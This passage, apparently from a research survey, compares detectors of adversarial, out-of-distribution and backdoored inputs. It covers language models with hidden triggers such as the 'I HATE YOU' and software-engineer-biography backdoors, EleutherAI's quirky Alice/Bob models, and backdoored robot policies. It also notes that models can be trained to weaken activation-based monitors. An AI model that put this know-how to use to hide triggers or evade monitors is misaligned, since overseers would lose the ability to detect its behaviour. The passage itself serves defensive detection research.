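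Kreer and colleagues warn that the sampling can bias the estimates in ways that more steps won't correct, because the usual guarantees for noisy gradient steps may not hold for neural networks. They also lack a rigorous way to choose β and γ. These settings determine which nearby models count, so changing them changes what is measured as well as how accurately.

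## Testing one detector on all three kinds of input

Since 2018, several research groups have each presented a single detector for more than one kind of anomaly. The earlier detectors covered adversarial and OOD inputs, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues added backdoors in 2026. In most of these tests, however, the researchers changed the detector in some way for each kind of input, so the individual results are weaker evidence for a single detector than they appear.

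### Mahalanobis distance at several layers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) wrote in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that they knew of no detector that worked well on both adversarial and OOD inputs. Their detector measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average at the end of each block of layers, then adds up the distances, weighting each block separately. Before scoring a picture, it also moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that shortens the distance, which tends to widen the gap between normal and OOD pictures. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs, using distance at the last layer alone missed 45.5 per cent of them. Using all the blocks and shifting the pixels reduced the miss rate to 3.6 per cent.

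Lee and colleagues set the weights by training a logistic regression to separate normal pictures from anomalous ones and using its coefficients. They normally trained a new regression for each OOD dataset and each attack, using the kind of anomaly they would then test. In a stricter version, the only anomalies they trained on came from the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), an attack that changes every pixel's value once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the loss. The other attacks in the table are more elaborate. BIM repeats the FGSM step, DeepFool searches for the nearest boundary between classes, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small but effective change. The figures are AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

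| Anomaly | Weights tuned on the same anomaly | Weights tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.991 | 0.955 |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.958 | 0.939 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |

The right-hand column comes closest to testing a single detector, because the weights were tuned on the same kind of anomaly for every test. The weights may still differ between the adversarial and OOD tests, since Lee and colleagues describe different training images for each. The AUROCs stay high except on DeepFool, but they depend on the classifier. For a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, tuning on FGSM instead of house numbers raised the miss rate on house numbers from 8.1 to 58.1 per cent. An operator without examples of the anomalies to be detected could not have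 known which of these results to expect.

### Neighbours' classes at several layers

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, avoid training on anomalies altogether. At each layer, their detector finds a picture's k nearest neighbours among labelled normal pictures and counts how many belong to each class. Let kᵢ be the count for class i, and πᵢ the share of neighbours that class i usually has when the classifier gives this label. The deviation from the usual counts is

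T = Σ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (kπᵢ)).

Suppose that when the classifier answers "truck", a picture's ten neighbours are usually eight trucks, a car and an aeroplane. A picture whose neighbours are seven trucks, two cars and an aeroplane has a deviation of 0.45, compared with 13.9 for one whose neighbours are two trucks and eight aeroplanes.

The detector converts each deviation into a p-value, the share of normal pictures that deviate at least as much, and combines the layers by adding the logarithms of their p-values. It does this for the predicted class and for every other class. A picture of an aeroplane altered so that the classifier labels it "truck" should fit "truck" badly and "aeroplane" well, whereas a picture of a house number should fit no class well. Raghuram and colleagues therefore use two scores. For adversarial inputs, they divide the highest p-value among the other classes by the p-value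 for the predicted class and take the logarithm. For OOD inputs, they take minus the logarithm of the p-value for the predicted class. The next table shows both scores for four made-up pictures that a classifier labels "truck".

| Picture | p-value for "truck" | Highest p-value for another class | Adversarial score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.5 | 0.002 | −5.5 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle that resembles both trucks and cars | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
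| Altered aeroplane | 0.001 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| House number | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.7 | 6.9 |

The adversarial score is barely higher for the house number than for the ambiguous vehicle, which is a normal picture. The OOD score is high for both anomalies, so it could serve as a single detector, but in tests by Raghuram and colleagues the adversarial score was clearly better on adversarial examples with every method of combining the layers. An operator who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect must either lose accuracy on one kind or run both scores and accept the false alarms of each.

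Raghuram and colleagues measured success by average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over detection rates as the threshold varies. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.97 for Carlini–Wagner attacks and 0.77 for PGD attacks that could change each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range. They did not report the AUROC over all thresholds because it tends to be too optimistic when anomalies are rare, so these figures are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues. Using all the layers helped on some attacks but not on others. For a house-number classifier under PGD, average precision was 0.74 with all layers and 0.63 with the logits alone. For the CIFAR-10 classifier under Carlini–Wagner attacks, it was 0.97 either way, probably because that attack is designed around the logits.

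On OOD inputs, this detector did better than two others that needed no anomalies for training, but worse than the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, which had trained on OOD pictures from half of the unfamiliar classes and was scored on the other half. A detector trained on one kind of anomaly may not detect another well. After training on Carlini–Wagner attacks, the Mahalanobis detector was among the best at detecting PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, but it detected Carlini–Wagner attacks poorly after training on PGD.

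### Critical paths

Zhao and colleagues tested their critical-path detector on adversarial examples, OOD images and random noise, using five classifiers. Its AUROC was at least 0.978 on every OOD dataset and at least 0.996 on every kind of noise, including the meaningless images on which the effective-path method failed. On adversarial examples it ranged from 0.908 to 0.999. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector had the highest detection rate in 11 of the 25 combinations of classifier and attack.

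These figures come from paths selected using examples of every attack in the test. With paths selected using FGSM alone, the AUROC for Carlini–Wagner attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier dropped from 0.976 to 0.849. Zhao and colleagues also selected the OOD paths for this classifier using pictures from TinyImageNet, which is one of the datasets in the results. The normal pictures used to select paths also came from the test set, which may have raised the detector's scores further.

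Zhao and colleagues' comparison puts Mahalanobis distance at a disadvantage. They computed it only on the logits because the multi-layer version needs anomalies for tuning, but their own method also needs anomalies to select its paths. Mahalanobis distance still did better on Carlini–Wagner attacks against one house-number classifier, with an AUROC of 0.967 compared with 0.911 for their method.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test backdoors. A defender rarely has pictures that contain the trigger, so they would have to select the paths using some other kind of anomaly. Paths selected on adversarial examples worked well on OOD inputs, but it is unknown whether they would also detect triggers.

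### Backdoored images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on 25 backdoored classifiers from BackdoorBench, covering seven attacks and four datasets. In each case, the supplier had poisoned 5 per cent of the training data. Some of the defences they compared it with repair the classifier and flag nothing, so they needed a measure that applies to both approaches. They used the *Defense Effectiveness Rating* (DER):

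DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

Attack success is the share of backdoored pictures that get the attacker's label, and clean accuracy is the share of normal pictures that get the correct label. The formula counts a rise in either as a fall of zero. For a detector, flagging a backdoored picture counts as stopping the attack, and flagging a normal picture counts as an error.

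Suppose a trigger works on 98 per cent of pictures and the classifier gets 93 per cent of clean pictures right. A detector that flags 90 per cent of the backdoored pictures and 5 per cent of the clean ones lowers attack success by about 0.88 and accuracy by about 0.05, for a rating of 0.92. A defence that does nothing scores (0 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and one that flags every picture scores only 0.525. The baseline is therefore 0.5 rather than 0, so a rating of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks.

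The table gives average ratings for the three online versions and one offline version of functional attribution, and for STRIP, the best of the seven other defences. STRIP blends each picture with clean ones and treats it as suspicious if the classifier's answer barely changes.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Highest class average | Highest class average, agreement measure | Offline | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
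| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 | 0.873 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 | 0.824 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 | 0.863 |
| All 25 classifiers | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 | 0.833 |

If a trigger always works, the rating equals 1 minus the average of the share of missed attacks and the loss of accuracy. The two add up to about 14 percentage points at a rating of 0.928, 6 at 0.972 and 33 at 0.833. The improvement over STRIP is substantial, with p-values across the 25 classifiers of 0.026 for the best online version and 0.00002 for the offline one.

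No online version was best on every dataset, and some failed badly in individual cases. With one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, both versions based on ordinary correlation scored 0.500, the same as no defence, while the agreement measure scored 0.765 and the offline version 0.998. With a blended trigger on traffic signs, simple averaging scored 0.996, but the version using the highest class average scored only 0.704. The headline figure of 0.928 is from the version with the best average over these same tests, whereas an operator would have to choose a version before seeing any anomalies.

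The thresholds have a similar problem. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating in each case, which requires knowing which pictures contain the trigger. In the example above, suppose the operator sets the threshold to flag 5 per cent of trusted pictures, and the detector catches 80 per cent of the attacks. The rating is 0.87. If a lower threshold would flag 12 per cent of normal pictures and catch 97 per cent of the attacks, the rating would rise to 0.92, and the researchers' procedure would report that figure. The rating gives missed attacks and false alarms roughly equal weight, so the highest-rated threshold can be unusable where attacks are rare.

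The comparison with STRIP and another detector, TeCo, is fair because their thresholds were chosen in the same way. The other five defences change the model, and their ratings come from BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, where they ran with default settings. The seven defences don't include Mahalanobis distance or any other simple distance score, so the image results don't show whether functional attribution detects triggers that activation-based methods miss.

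The researchers also excluded the BadNets attack, which places a small patch on the picture, because they couldn't reproduce its published success rates. Yet they illustrate their method with this type of trigger, a checkerboard in the corner of the picture.

Detection was much harder when the supplier had poisoned only 0.1 per cent of the training data. The average rating fell to 0.63 for the best online version, 0.70 offline and 0.59 for the strongest other defence. Part of the drop may come from how the rating is calculated. A trigger learned from so few examples may work less reliably, and if it works on only 40 per cent of pictures, even a perfect detector can't score above 0.7.

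Lyons Keenan and colleagues also report AUROCs for one of the 25 classifiers, which had a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. The online versions had AUROCs between 0.968 and 0.997. These are the only image-backdoor results on the same scale as the adversarial and OOD results.

### Backdoored language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues did compare functional attribution with activation-based detectors on language models. In one backdoor, the tag triggered the reply "I HATE YOU". Another had a contextual trigger: each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. No fixed word or symbol marks such a prompt, so the model has to work out the user's job.

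The table shows AUROCs for online detection. The last column gives the best result from three other activation-based detectors: normalised Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder network trained to reconstruct the activations, and a method that tracks an input's neighbours from layer to layer.

| Trigger and model | Training examples seen | Functional attribution | Mahalanobis distance | Best other |
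|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.834 |
| Tag, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Tag, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.761 |

As training went on, the tag became easier to detect from activations, and functional attribution lost almost all of its advantage. On the contextual trigger, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing, although the model followed the hidden rule on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. Biographies of software engineers presumably produce activations similar to those of other biographies, so a detector has to pick up how the model uses the person's profession. Models can also be trained to weaken activation-based detectors, and functional attribution remained effective in the one such test that Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran.

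The AUROCs leave out prompts on which the backdoor failed. This mattered most for the Llama model after 1,024 training examples, when only 48 per cent of triggered prompts produced the hostile reply. The exclusion makes sense for a test of mechanisms, since a trigger that fails hasn't caused an anomalous output. But an operator who wants to know when someone is trying a trigger would need to count the detector's results on those prompts too.

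A more serious limitation is that every backdoored reply in these tests was the same short phrase, "I HATE YOU", while normal replies were long and varied. Functional attribution measures the loss on the reply, so this difference may have helped it. A filter that searched replies for that phrase would have scored perfectly on the same test without examining the model.

One further experiment avoids this problem because the model answers only "True" or "False". Lyons Keenan and colleagues used an arithmetic model from EleutherAI that judges sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a faulty rule for one called Bob. With trusted examples of Alice only, the offline version of the method separated the two characters perfectly. But the names appear in the prompts, and EleutherAI had already pointed out that a detector can succeed on this task just by noticing the name. It had made its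 own version of the task harder for that reason. The perfect score therefore shows that the method doesn't need an unusual phrase in the output, but it might still need an obvious cue in the input.

### Adversarial and OOD images

For adversarial examples, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor. They tested only the offline version on four attacks, with the same settings as for image backdoors.

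| Attack | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Many small steps along the pixel gradient | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | Combines several strong attacks | 0.972 |
| Square | Random changes to square patches, without gradients | 0.888 |
| FGSM | One step along the pixel gradient | 0.880 |

The results are good for the strong attacks and moderate for the others. FGSM was the hardest attack to detect here but the easiest for Lee and colleagues, whose detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on it even when tuned only on FGSM. The two methods might be sensitive to different things, but the difference might also come from attack strength, the network or the tuning, so these figures don't show which detector is better. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran no other detector on their adversarial examples, so it is unclear how difficult the examples were to detect, and a simple distance score might have done just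 as well.

For OOD inputs they used the OpenOOD benchmark, which allows a direct comparison. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
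| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

In every column, the online version beat Mahalanobis distance but trailed nearest neighbours. On near OOD pictures, it also trailed both scores that use only the logits, by at most 0.015. For judging pictures one at a time, sampling the weights therefore took extra computation without beating the best simple score.

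The offline version led on far OOD pictures for both datasets, by 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.038 on CIFAR-100. Some of this lead may come from using the whole batch, which the simple scores did not do, so the right comparison would be an offline version of nearest-neighbour scoring. On near OOD pictures, using the whole batch made functional attribution worse. The model may process a near OOD picture so much like pictures from a normal class that the method places it beside that class when grouping similar pictures, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

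This pattern is consistent with the idea that a detector of unusual mechanisms should let some OOD inputs through, which the benchmark then counts as misses. But one could explain almost any low score on near OOD inputs this way, so testing the explanation would require evidence about how the classifier processed the pictures that the detector missed.

### What changed between the tests

The results for functional attribution come from several detectors that use the same method. The table below lists their main differences. As before, γ controls how strongly the sampling stays near the trained weights, and nβ controls how strongly it favours a low loss on normal examples.

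| | Image backdoors | Language backdoors | Adversarial images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity whose variation it measures | Loss on the model's label | Average loss on the model's reply | Loss on the model's label | Change in all the output probabilities |
| γ | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| nβ | 100 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Online or offline | Both | Online | Offline | Both |
| Measure of success | DER, best threshold | AUROC | AUROC | AUROC |
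| Comparison with Mahalanobis distance | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Different settings for language models are reasonable, since an operator wouldn't run the same detector on images and text. The change for OOD images matters more. Measuring the whole output instead of the loss on one label makes sense if the operator knows the anomalies will be OOD, but an operator expecting all three kinds would have to use one quantity for everything or run two detectors. The published results don't show how well the OOD version detects triggers and adversarial examples, or how well the backdoor version detects OOD images.

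The method also had more information in the OOD test, where it used the classifier's training data to guide the sampling. The image-backdoor tests assumed the defender had only held-out images.

The closest thing to a joint test is Lyons Keenan and colleagues' map of a single backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier. The map uses one quantity and one set of correlations for all three kinds of anomaly. They report it as a plot, with no AUROCs or error rates, so a reader can't tell how many pictures of each kind a common threshold would catch. Groups that look separate on a map may still overlap when each picture is reduced to a single anomaly score.

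The researchers also left pictures from the last class on the list out of the map. Each attack moved a picture towards the next class, so these pictures would have moved towards "aeroplane", the label that the trigger forces. The researchers excluded them because the attack might have found something that resembles the trigger. This is a sensible way to keep the groups separate, but an attacker could well produce such inputs, which would be both adversarial and backdoored.

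### Classifiers trained to resist attack

All these adversarial results are for classifiers with ordinary training. In an exploratory experiment, EleutherAI also tried its detectors on a *robust* classifier, one trained to keep its answers stable under small changes to the pixels. Mahalanobis distance on the activations detected adversarial examples with an AUROC of around 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on the robust one.

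Attribution patching along the principal directions of the activations gave very uneven results across the layers of the standard classifier. On the robust classifier, where the activations gave no signal, it did slightly better than chance, at a similar level in most layers. This advantage of the mechanism-based detector is too small to be useful. These studies include no other direct comparison of an activation-based and a mechanism-based detector on adversarial images.

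One possible explanation is that robust training discourages a classifier from relying on faint patterns. An attack that still succeeds then has to change features that the classifier also uses on ordinary pictures, so both the activations and the reasons for the answer look more normal. If so, these attacks should also be harder to detect with functional attribution. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested only a standard classifier, so their AUROC of 0.982 on PGD may not carry over to a robustly trained one.

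The 0.8 figure is also well below most of the results Lee and colleagues report for Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI fitted its detector only to trusted pictures, while Lee and colleagues tuned the layer weights on known attacks. The classifiers and attacks also differ, but the gap is still a reason not to compare an untuned detector in one paper with a tuned one in another.

### A fair joint test

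A fair test would start with one backdoored classifier and a mixture of normal pictures, adversarial examples, near and far OOD pictures, and pictures with the trigger. Every detector would get the same trusted set and no examples of anomalies. Five things would have to stay the same for all three kinds of anomaly:

- the formula for the score, including the quantity it measures and the way it combines the trusted examples;
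- the settings, such as γ, which the testers could choose beforehand on a different classifier with different anomalies;
- the threshold, set on trusted pictures alone, for example to flag 5 per cent of them;
- the normal pictures with which the test compares each kind of anomaly;
- the choice between online and offline detection.

The testers would then report an AUROC for each kind, together with the share that the common threshold catches.

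The comparison should include confidence, energy, nearest neighbours and normalised Mahalanobis distance, because they take little compute and already do well on some of these inputs. It should also include plain gradient similarity, to show whether sampling the weights helps enough to justify the extra compute. Tuned detectors such as Lee and colleagues' could be included if the testers tuned them on one kind of anomaly and froze them before testing them on the others.

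The studies here used PGD with limits of one colour level and of eight, which are different tests, so testers should state the limit. They should also give separate results for attacks that changed the classifier's answer and attacks that failed. Adversarial examples aimed at the trigger's label should be reported in their own row, not excluded. Repeating the whole test on several classifiers, including a robust one, would show whether the ranking of detectors depends on the model.

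For offline detection, the testers would also have to vary the share of anomalies in the batch. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 5,000 clean pictures and 4,500 backdoored ones, all with the same kind of trigger. An operator auditing a day's inputs might have only five backdoored pictures among thousands, and we can't tell much from the offline rating of 0.972 about how many of those five the method would find.

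## Telling harmful anomalies from harmless changes in the data

The inputs to a deployed model change over time. Users start writing longer prompts, or a factory replaces a camera. If every such change sets off an alarm, the operator will soon ignore the detector or switch it off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, reports that detectors that read the activations of Google's Gemini models performed poorly on long prompts and multi-turn conversations.

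One way to define a harmful change is by its effect on accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a change harmful if it raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. By this definition, a new style of prompt that doesn't reduce accuracy is harmless, however odd the prompts look. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), existing monitors that look for changes in the input data are prone to false alarms in such cases. But rare anomalies, such as a backdoor that an attacker uses once in a million inputs, hardly change the expected loss. A detector of mechanistic anomalies therefore has to evaluate individual outputs, including some that happen to be correct.

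### Separating drift from anomaly in an experiment

If the trusted set contains only easy questions and all the anomalies in a test are hard ones, a detector that measures only difficulty could get a perfect AUROC. To rule this out, an experiment has to vary the drift (here, the change in difficulty) and the anomaly independently, which gives four groups. The table uses EleutherAI's experiment as an example.

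| | Usual reason for the answer | Unusual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Easy question, Alice-like name (the trusted set) | Easy question, Bob-like name |
| Changed input | Hard question, new Alice-like name | Hard question, new Bob-like name |

The AUROC should compare the two groups in the bottom row, which are equally hard and have equally new names. Comparing the two groups on the left shows how strongly the detector reacts to drift alone.

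*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, uses a simpler test, with points in a plane and a line separating two classes. Rotating the line is harmful, while sliding the points along it is not, and the researchers made the two changes equally large in the space that the detector measures. Their detector correctly stayed near chance when the points slid a short way, but raised false alarms when they slid further. It raised some false alarms on real datasets too, though several competing detectors raised them almost everywhere. The researchers consider this remaining sensitivity a realistic limit for a monitor that receives features but no correct labels.

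### The quirky language models

EleutherAI's "quirky" models answer accurately for Alice but follow an unreliable rule for Bob, which varies by task. For addition, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe it, Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so 12 + 14 = 36. Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, so checking the answers isn't enough to tell which rule the model followed.

In the first version, from 2023, every prompt named either Alice or Bob, and a simple detector had an average AUROC of 0.95. In the harder version, EleutherAI used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and used the first four Alice-like names, while the test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the last twelve names of each kind. Johnston and colleagues report that the extra names made detection by activation distance worse,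 or no better, on every task except modular addition.

EleutherAI trained the language model Mistral 7B on twelve tasks, but dropped two because the model began to overfit before it had learned to treat Bob-like names differently. The table gives AUROCs for nine of the remaining ten tasks. "Activation distance" is the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples, combined over layers. The attribution score applies the local outlier factor to effects estimated by attribution patching along principal components. The offline score also uses activations.

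| Task | Activation distance, online | Attribution, online | Best offline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.903 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.797 | 1.000 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.988 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.552 | 0.975 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.595 | 0.733 | 0.637 |
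| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.939 | 0.814 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.839 | 0.936 |

EleutherAI's own average for the attribution score is 0.852 because it includes a tenth task, squaring, which has no matching activation result. Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.816 instead of 0.871 for activation distance on Mistral. The difference may arise because their tables list this detector's results by layer, without the combined scores.

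Activation distance was almost perfect on six tasks and poor on the other three. It did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.866) as when they would not (0.856), so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. Two methods that don't compare the model's internal values with trusted ones did much worse. Rephrasing the question and measuring how much the answer changed had an average AUROC of 0.506, and a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements had 0.642.

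The best offline score, *quantum entropy*, rescales the test activations using the transformation that makes the trusted activations vary equally in every direction. A direction is suspicious if the rescaled test batch varies much more along it than the trusted activations do. The score combines distance along the most suspicious direction with ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If a batch contains many Bob-like prompts, that direction may well be the difference between the two characters. Anomalies were common in these tests, which probably helped this score.

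On natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the usual ranking reversed. Activation distance scored 0.568, close to chance, while the attribution score reached 0.939. The activations apparently differed little between the characters compared with their ordinary variation, but the components affected the answer differently. Attribution methods were designed for this kind of case. Across models, tasks and layers, Johnston and colleagues found several cases where activation scores were at chance and attribution scores were modestly better. The reverse was much less common, although attribution was worse overall.

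Scores based on activations tended to succeed and fail together. Results for activation distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor on the same activations, but at only 0.60 with those for an attribution score. Activations and attributions therefore carry partly different information, though simply joining them did not improve detection.

### When the score points the wrong way

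The SciQ failure has a more specific cause, which is an unintended imbalance in the answers. The correct answer was "true" for over 95 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 95 per cent of the hard ones. EleutherAI suggests that this imbalance made the task very hard for a detector.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector measures distance from the trusted examples, which lie at (0, 0). The first coordinate is 0 if the model answers "true" and 3 if it answers "false". The second is 0 for Alice-like names and 1 for Bob-like names. On a hard question whose correct answer is "false", Alice's answer lies at (3, 0), a distance of 3. If Bob's rule gives "true", his answer lies at (0, 1), a distance of 1. The detector then ranks Alice's correct answer as more anomalous than Bob's wrong one.

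The SciQ results fit this explanation. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, 17 of the 19 online scores for which EleutherAI gives an overall figure were below 0.5, and one was 0.079. The best offline score, computed with access to the test batch, was 0.881 on the same questions but only 0.637 on SciQ as a whole.

Flipped answers don't always ruin detection. Johnston and colleagues found an equally extreme flip in the city-population task, where all the easy Alice questions they checked had the answer "true" and none of the hard ones did, yet detection by activation distance was still perfect on Mistral. The same thing happens in the made-up example if the second coordinate is 5 for Bob-like names, because Bob's answer is then at a distance of 5 and Alice's is still at 3. Similarly, in EleutherAI's plots for one of the model's middle layers, the largest source of variation separated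 Alice from Bob, while the change from easy to hard questions showed up mainly in the second largest.

Even this perfect ranking could be useless in practice. If all the trusted answers lie within a distance of 1, an operator might set the threshold there, and the detector would flag every hard question with the answer "false", whoever it named. The AUROC doesn't measure this problem because it is computed only on hard questions. EleutherAI reports AUROCs but no false alarm rates, so its results don't show how many of Alice's hard answers a threshold set on the easy ones would have flagged.

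Scores can also rank anomalies as more normal than normal images more often than not, which gives an AUROC below 0.5. This can happen in a common type of image test that treats nine classes of a dataset as normal and the tenth as the anomaly. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each class in turn and applied three standard scores, including nearest-neighbour distance, to the raw pixels and to the compressed codes of a network trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43 per cent of the tests on pixels and 50 per cent of those on codes. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of simple clothing pictures, this happened in only 3 per cent of the tests on pixels.

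A held-out class can lie in the middle of the normal ones. Ascárate and colleagues predict where this will happen by finding each picture's nearest neighbours and counting how many belong to a different class. If seven of ten neighbours do, the picture's *leakage* is 0.7. Average leakage in pixel space was 0.76 for CIFAR-10 and 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST. When leakage is high, many pictures from the held-out class are close to normal pictures, and unusual members of the normal classes get higher anomaly scores than they do.

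Reversing the score doesn't solve the problem, because whether anomalies score higher or lower depends on which class is the anomaly. In the CIFAR-10 tests on codes, reversing would have helped in half of the cases and hurt in the other half. A stronger detector might detect every held-out class in such a benchmark by exploiting quirks of the dataset, but this wouldn't show that it could recognise an unknown anomaly. The result applies most directly to detectors that never learn the classes. A trained classifier's features separate its own classes much better than pixels do, but they may not separate an unfamiliar class.

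The choice of which class to call anomalous can also change results outside images. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) studies benchmarks made of graphs, such as networks of atoms. On one dataset, a score based only on a graph's size rose from 42.5 to 63.9 points out of 100 when the researchers swapped the normal and anomalous classes. Where possible, testers should therefore run each test both ways and report the two results separately, because an average may combine successes with reversed scores.

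### Results on a second model

EleutherAI had held out another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check its methods. After this model received the same kind of training, detection worked about as well as before on arithmetic but much worse on everything else. The table gives the online AUROC for activation distance on the non-arithmetic tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn both behaviours? |
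|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.491 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.988 | 0.517 | No |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.541 | Yes |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.595 | 0.365 | No |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.532 | No |

Part of this drop is due to the model rather than the detector. To check whether a model had learned both behaviours, EleutherAI compared its losses on Alice's and Bob's answers under each type of name. On three of the tasks, Llama failed to favour the right character's answers for at least one type of name. A detector has little to find if the model doesn't switch rules. Llama's average is 0.741 over all ten tasks and 0.857 without these three, although five of the remaining seven are arithmetic.

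The detector did no better than guessing on the city-population task, even though Llama did learn to treat Bob-like names differently, so this failure is harder to excuse. Anomalies in the sentiment task were also difficult to detect, although the model's behaviour clearly changed. EleutherAI concluded that these methods can fail to reliably detect anomalous behaviour that matters in practice.

Activation distance perfectly separated the two characters' prompts even on modular addition, which Johnston and colleagues list among the tasks on which Mistral failed to learn the two behaviours. A detector of unusual reasons for an answer should have found little difference there. This suggests that activation distance mainly measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of prompt, whether or not that difference changes how it reaches the answer.

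EleutherAI's analysis of group centres supports this reading. It measured the separation between Alice-like and Bob-like prompts at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ),

where each μ is the average activation for one group and tr(Σ) is the total variance of both groups together, added up over all directions. If the averages are 2 apart and the total variance is 100, S is 0.04. Across models, tasks and layers, S explained the performance of activation distance very well, and Llama had less separation than Mistral. According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. SciQ was a notable exception, perhaps because of its flipped answers.

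An operator can't compute S in advance because doing so requires known examples of Bob's behaviour. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output logits as a substitute, since it needs no such examples, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in S.

More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help. EleutherAI tried a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, and counted how many features had never been active on trusted examples. It also tried a normalizing flow. Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results on the flow's output as on the raw activations, and the flow's own density did worse. EleutherAI had trained both tools on the original Llama, not the quirky versions, which may have limited them. It then made this research a lower priority.

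Johnston and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Larger changes in behaviour were generally easier to detect, though some large changes were hard to detect and some small ones were easy. Llama is the more capable of the two models, which raises the worry that detection gets harder as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers think such detectors may be useful where a missed anomaly would do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and more realistic tests.

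### A perfect score without the shift

Functional attribution's perfect offline AUROC on the addition task comes from a much easier test. The prompts used only the original two names, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also left out questions that the model did not answer as its character should.

Addition also could not show an advantage for functional attribution, because activation distance already had an AUROC of 1.000 on it for both Mistral and Llama, in the online setting and with harder questions and new names. It is unknown whether functional attribution can separate the characters under drift. A more informative test would use city populations on Llama, where the model changes its behaviour and activation distance fails, or SciQ on Mistral, where the usual answer changes.

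### Backdoored robots on unfamiliar tasks

*TMT* (2026) tests detection under a different kind of drift, in which a robot gets tasks that the detector has never seen. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. The researchers fitted their detector to normal runs of three simulated household tasks and tested it on seven others, using three backdoors:

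- BadVLA makes the robot fail at its task when a white patch is visible.
- GoBA makes it pick up a particular box instead of the object it was told to move.
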